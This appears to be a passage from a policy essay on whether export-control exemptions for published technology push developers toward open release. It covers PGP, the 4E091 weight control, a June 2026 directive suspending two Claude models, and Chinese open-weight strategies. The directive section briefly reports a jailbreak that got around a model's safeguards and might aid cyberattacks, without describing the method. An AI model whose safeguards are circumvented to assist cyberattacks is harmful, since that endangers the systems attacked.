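The dates for the kernel and Apache fit the same explanation, but export law was not the only obstacle. A US patent covered RSA, a method then used in most secure web connections, until September 2000. Towns told Debian's developers to leave packages with patent problems on the foreign server even after the export question was settled. Some of the growth in open source encryption after 2000 would therefore have happened without the new export rules.

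### A company that printed its source code

Because of the controls, the company behind PGP, a program for encrypting email, printed the source code of PGP 5.0 in a set of books in 1997. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and compiled an international version, so people abroad could use PGP 5.0 without anyone exporting it electronically. Exporting the books was lawful because the 1996 rule left printed source code outside the EAR.

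PGP shows that an exemption can affect how a company publishes its source code. It is weaker evidence that the controls led the company to publish the code at all, because the program's creator, Philip Zimmermann, had already released the source code for earlier versions and wanted outsiders to check it for flaws.

Later events also fit the idea that the controls gave the company an extra reason to publish. From January 2000, US companies could sell closed encryption products abroad much more easily. In February 2001, Zimmermann left Network Associates, which had bought the company, and said that its new managers had decided to publish less of PGP's source code. The easier rules may have made publishing the code less useful to them, but new managers often change strategy for other reasons.

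Most vendors had an incentive to publish their encryption source code only briefly, because the rule that let them publish it online also eased export requirements for closed products.

### Why 4E091 provides no direct test

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the 2025 control on model weights, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. As a result, no company had to choose between publishing a model and applying for a license. Those choices could have shown more clearly whether the exemption encourages developers to publish.

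A company might still have acted in advance during the four months between the rule's issue and the announcement. DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025, a week after the rule took effect, and Meta released Llama 4 that April. But both models were too small for 4E091 to cover, even if the developers had kept the weights closed.

OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. BIS had already promised not to enforce 4E091 by then, so OpenAI cannot have published them to avoid that control.

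### The June 2026 directive

The directive that led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide was a much more burdensome control. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

The order followed a warning from Amazon. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that might help people carry out cyberattacks. The administration said Anthropic had failed to take the concern seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known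 flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license if an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm considered the use of these grounds against every foreign person unprecedented. The order also departed from BIS's older view of remote access, which the firm traced to three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014.

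The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26, it let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The remaining restrictions ended on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

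#### Whether publishing was a way out

The essay in the Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out" in section 734.7, the EAR's definition of published material. This is doubtful for a hosted model, since customers receive its answers but not its weights. The argument would have been much stronger if Anthropic had posted the weights online, because section 744.22(b) covers only items subject to the EAR, and published technology is not subject to it. But the letter also relied directly on the 2018 act, so Commerce could have argued that an exclusion in its own regulations did not limit the order.

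Four members of Congress noticed that the government was treating closed and open models differently. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether open-weight models with similar capabilities remained unrestricted and whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard.

Anthropic did not publish the weights of either model. It called the order a misunderstanding, complied, and worked with the government to restore access. This is weak evidence against the incentive because the company expected a quick resolution, and publication would have been permanent. Publishing would also have given everyone a model without the safeguards at the center of the dispute, and might have provoked a harsher response from the government. Anthropic had also said in the same statement that the government should be able to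 block unsafe deployments through a fair legal process.

The ban was also short. If a model earns $1 billion a year at a steady rate, 18 days offline cost about $49 million, and few companies would give away such a model to save that amount. A year-long ban would give them a stronger reason to do so, and on June 12 nobody outside the government could be sure how long this one would last.

#### How others responded

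According to Mayer Brown, a developer other than Anthropic announced on June 26 that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of trusted partners. The developer called this a short-term step toward wider availability, but it had responded to the pressure by restricting access further rather than publishing. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

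The Japanese lab that advertised its model as free from the risk of export controls evidently hoped to win customers who feared losing access. But a closed model hosted in Japan could also offer independence from US rules, so the slogan alone does not show that the directive made anyone publish weights.

The strongest effect may have been on customers. A bank that lost access to Fable 5 overnight had a new reason to prefer a model it could keep on its own computers. If many customers came to prefer such models, the value of open release (O in the decision model) rose for developers, whether or not they feared a directive.

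### The August 2026 review framework

President Trump signed an executive order in early June that called for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. On August 4, officials showed companies the resulting framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defined neither term clearly. The framework also stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

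Under the framework, a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before launch. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the company has to limit its own employees' access. Limiting access could hurt a company that uses its newest model to write software or do research. Thirty days is about 8 percent of the first year after a model is ready for release, but the delay to launch may be shorter because the company can finish other preparations during the review.

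A company can decline the review, so the review should be no more of a burden than refusing it, though refusing may have significant consequences. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that some industry representatives saw a risk in releasing a model without the review. After what had happened to Anthropic in June, a company might reasonably worry about offending the same government.

#### Why officials left out open models

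The White House did not publicly explain the exclusion. Tech Brew offered two reasons: competition with China, and the fact that anyone can remove the safeguards from open weights, so reviewing them would achieve little. The second is a poor reason to skip testing altogether, since the government could still measure what a model can do without safeguards.

Officials' public remarks better support the competitive explanation. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told an interviewer that the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build American open source AI. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported similar remarks from a visit to Las Vegas. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the administration feared a small group of closed AI companies more than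 Chinese competition.

The exclusion may have been meant to encourage American releases, but a former White House adviser told Axios that it might also help Chinese open-source companies. Those companies were always unlikely to submit models to a voluntary US review, and the administration had been considering separate measures against them, including limits on hosting Chinese models in the United States.

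#### An exclusion that might not last

Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told the companies at the same meeting that they might extend the framework to open models. Nine days later, on August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to do so for open models that matched the most advanced closed ones. A company deciding how to release its next large model, possibly months later, could hardly count on the exclusion still applying.

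It would also have had trouble reading the terms. Another *Scoop* from Axios (2026), published on September 9, reported that attendees had not been allowed to copy or photograph the final document and were relying largely on memory. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the framework was still unpublished in September. The White House does not seem to have announced the expansion to open models since then.

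#### Exclusion as a disadvantage

Some open-weight companies did not welcome the exclusion. Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that open-weight companies were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Some argued that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

An exemption might therefore hurt the developer that receives it, though exemptions are usually seen as a benefit. Suppose a hospital is choosing between an open and a closed model of equal quality, and only the closed one has passed a government security test. The open model's developer has avoided a month's delay but may lose the sale. An export license doesn't reassure customers in the same way, because it concerns who may receive a product, not how safe it is. The August exclusion is therefore a poor guide to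 how developers would respond to an exemption from export controls.

Nolan also reported the more familiar view that companies trying to catch up with the leaders could benefit from fewer regulatory obstacles. No company in these reports said it had decided to publish a model because of the exclusion.

### Commercial reasons for publishing

Many developers publish weights when export rules give them no reason to. The best evidence comes from China, where companies have released powerful open models that were too small for 4E091 to cover. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University study, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found more than a dozen Chinese organizations developing and openly releasing powerful models.

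Alibaba has a large cloud business and includes its Qwen models in systems it sells to companies and governments. Singapore's national AI program chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, which may bring Alibaba cloud customers from elsewhere in Southeast Asia. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no comparable cloud business and work with partners to install models for clients. By one count, at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had adopted versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025.

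Wide use can make these strategies more valuable. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 percent. In September 2025, 63 percent of the new adapted models on the site were based on Chinese models. But downloads bring in no money by themselves, and the researchers are uncertain how profitable the companies' strategies will be.

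Reputation is another motive, as researchers at these companies see open release as a way to gain credibility abroad. Moonshot's license for Kimi K2 is permissive but requires credit from businesses that deploy the model at a scale of more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A company that only wanted to escape a control on closed weights would not need this term.

Competition can also push a company toward openness. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute such changes partly to the success of rivals' open models. Baidu later kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, so a company can switch between open and closed releases without any change in how export rules treat published weights.

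The Chinese government has encouraged open source AI for years, mainly by creating favorable conditions rather than through direct subsidies. It also uses openness in diplomacy, contrasting it with American export controls. DeepSeek, however, seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. The study warned in 2025 that official support might not last, and Beijing's draft controls of October 2026 have made that warning more relevant.

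#### The American industry letter

The open letter of July 24, 2026, which Nvidia and Microsoft published, gives similar reasons from the users' side. It argues that organizations save money by using small, specialized models for routine work and leaving the most expensive ones for hard problems. It adds that they can keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. The letter asks policymakers to expand access to computing power and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

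More than 200 organizations signed. Chipmakers and cloud companies can profit when other people run free models, and companies that build applications can spend less on the models they use. OpenAI and Google also signed, although both keep their most advanced models closed. Signing therefore shows support for other people's freedom to publish, but it is weak evidence of what the signer will do with its own best model.

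The letter does not mention avoiding export controls as a benefit of openness. This fits the view that commercial motives matter more, but it is weak evidence, because a company asking the government not to restrict it would be unwise to say that its product helps people avoid government rules.

### What release dates can show

Counting open releases shortly before and after an exemption took effect can miss its influence. Debian's encryption packages reached the main archive 26 months after the January 2000 rule, so a comparison of the few months on either side would have shown no effect. The link between the rule and the packages' move is convincing because Towns stated it at the time and Thomsen recorded the legal questions that had caused the delay.

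The licenses for Chinese models became more permissive soon after BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, DeepSeek's terms for V3 in December 2024 limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, while R1 came out under the MIT License a month later. This timing doesn't show that DeepSeek changed its terms to make sure its weights counted as published, because the models were too small for the control to cover and competition for users is enough to explain the change.

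A better test would compare developers that a control affects with similar ones that it does not. If an enforced rule like 4E091 encouraged publication, open releases should become more common among models just above the threshold than among those just below it. The test would need many models, but only a few companies train the largest ones. If five companies were above the threshold, one company's decision to publish would raise the share of open releases from zero to 20 percent.

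Evidence from inside a company could establish why it published a particular model. The most useful evidence would show that the company planned to keep the model closed, then decided to publish it and gave the cost of licensing as the reason. A statement made after the release would be less reliable, because companies like to present commercial decisions as matters of principle.

Open developers can also influence the exemption. BIS wrote its 2000 rule partly to accommodate open source development that was already widespread. In 2026, the industry letter appeared eleven days before officials presented the framework that left out open models. According to Mitchell, Nvidia's chief executive met President Trump and the secretaries of commerce and the treasury between those two events. The companies that benefit from open models had organized and asked for favorable treatment before they received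 it, though this does not prove that lobbying produced the exclusion.
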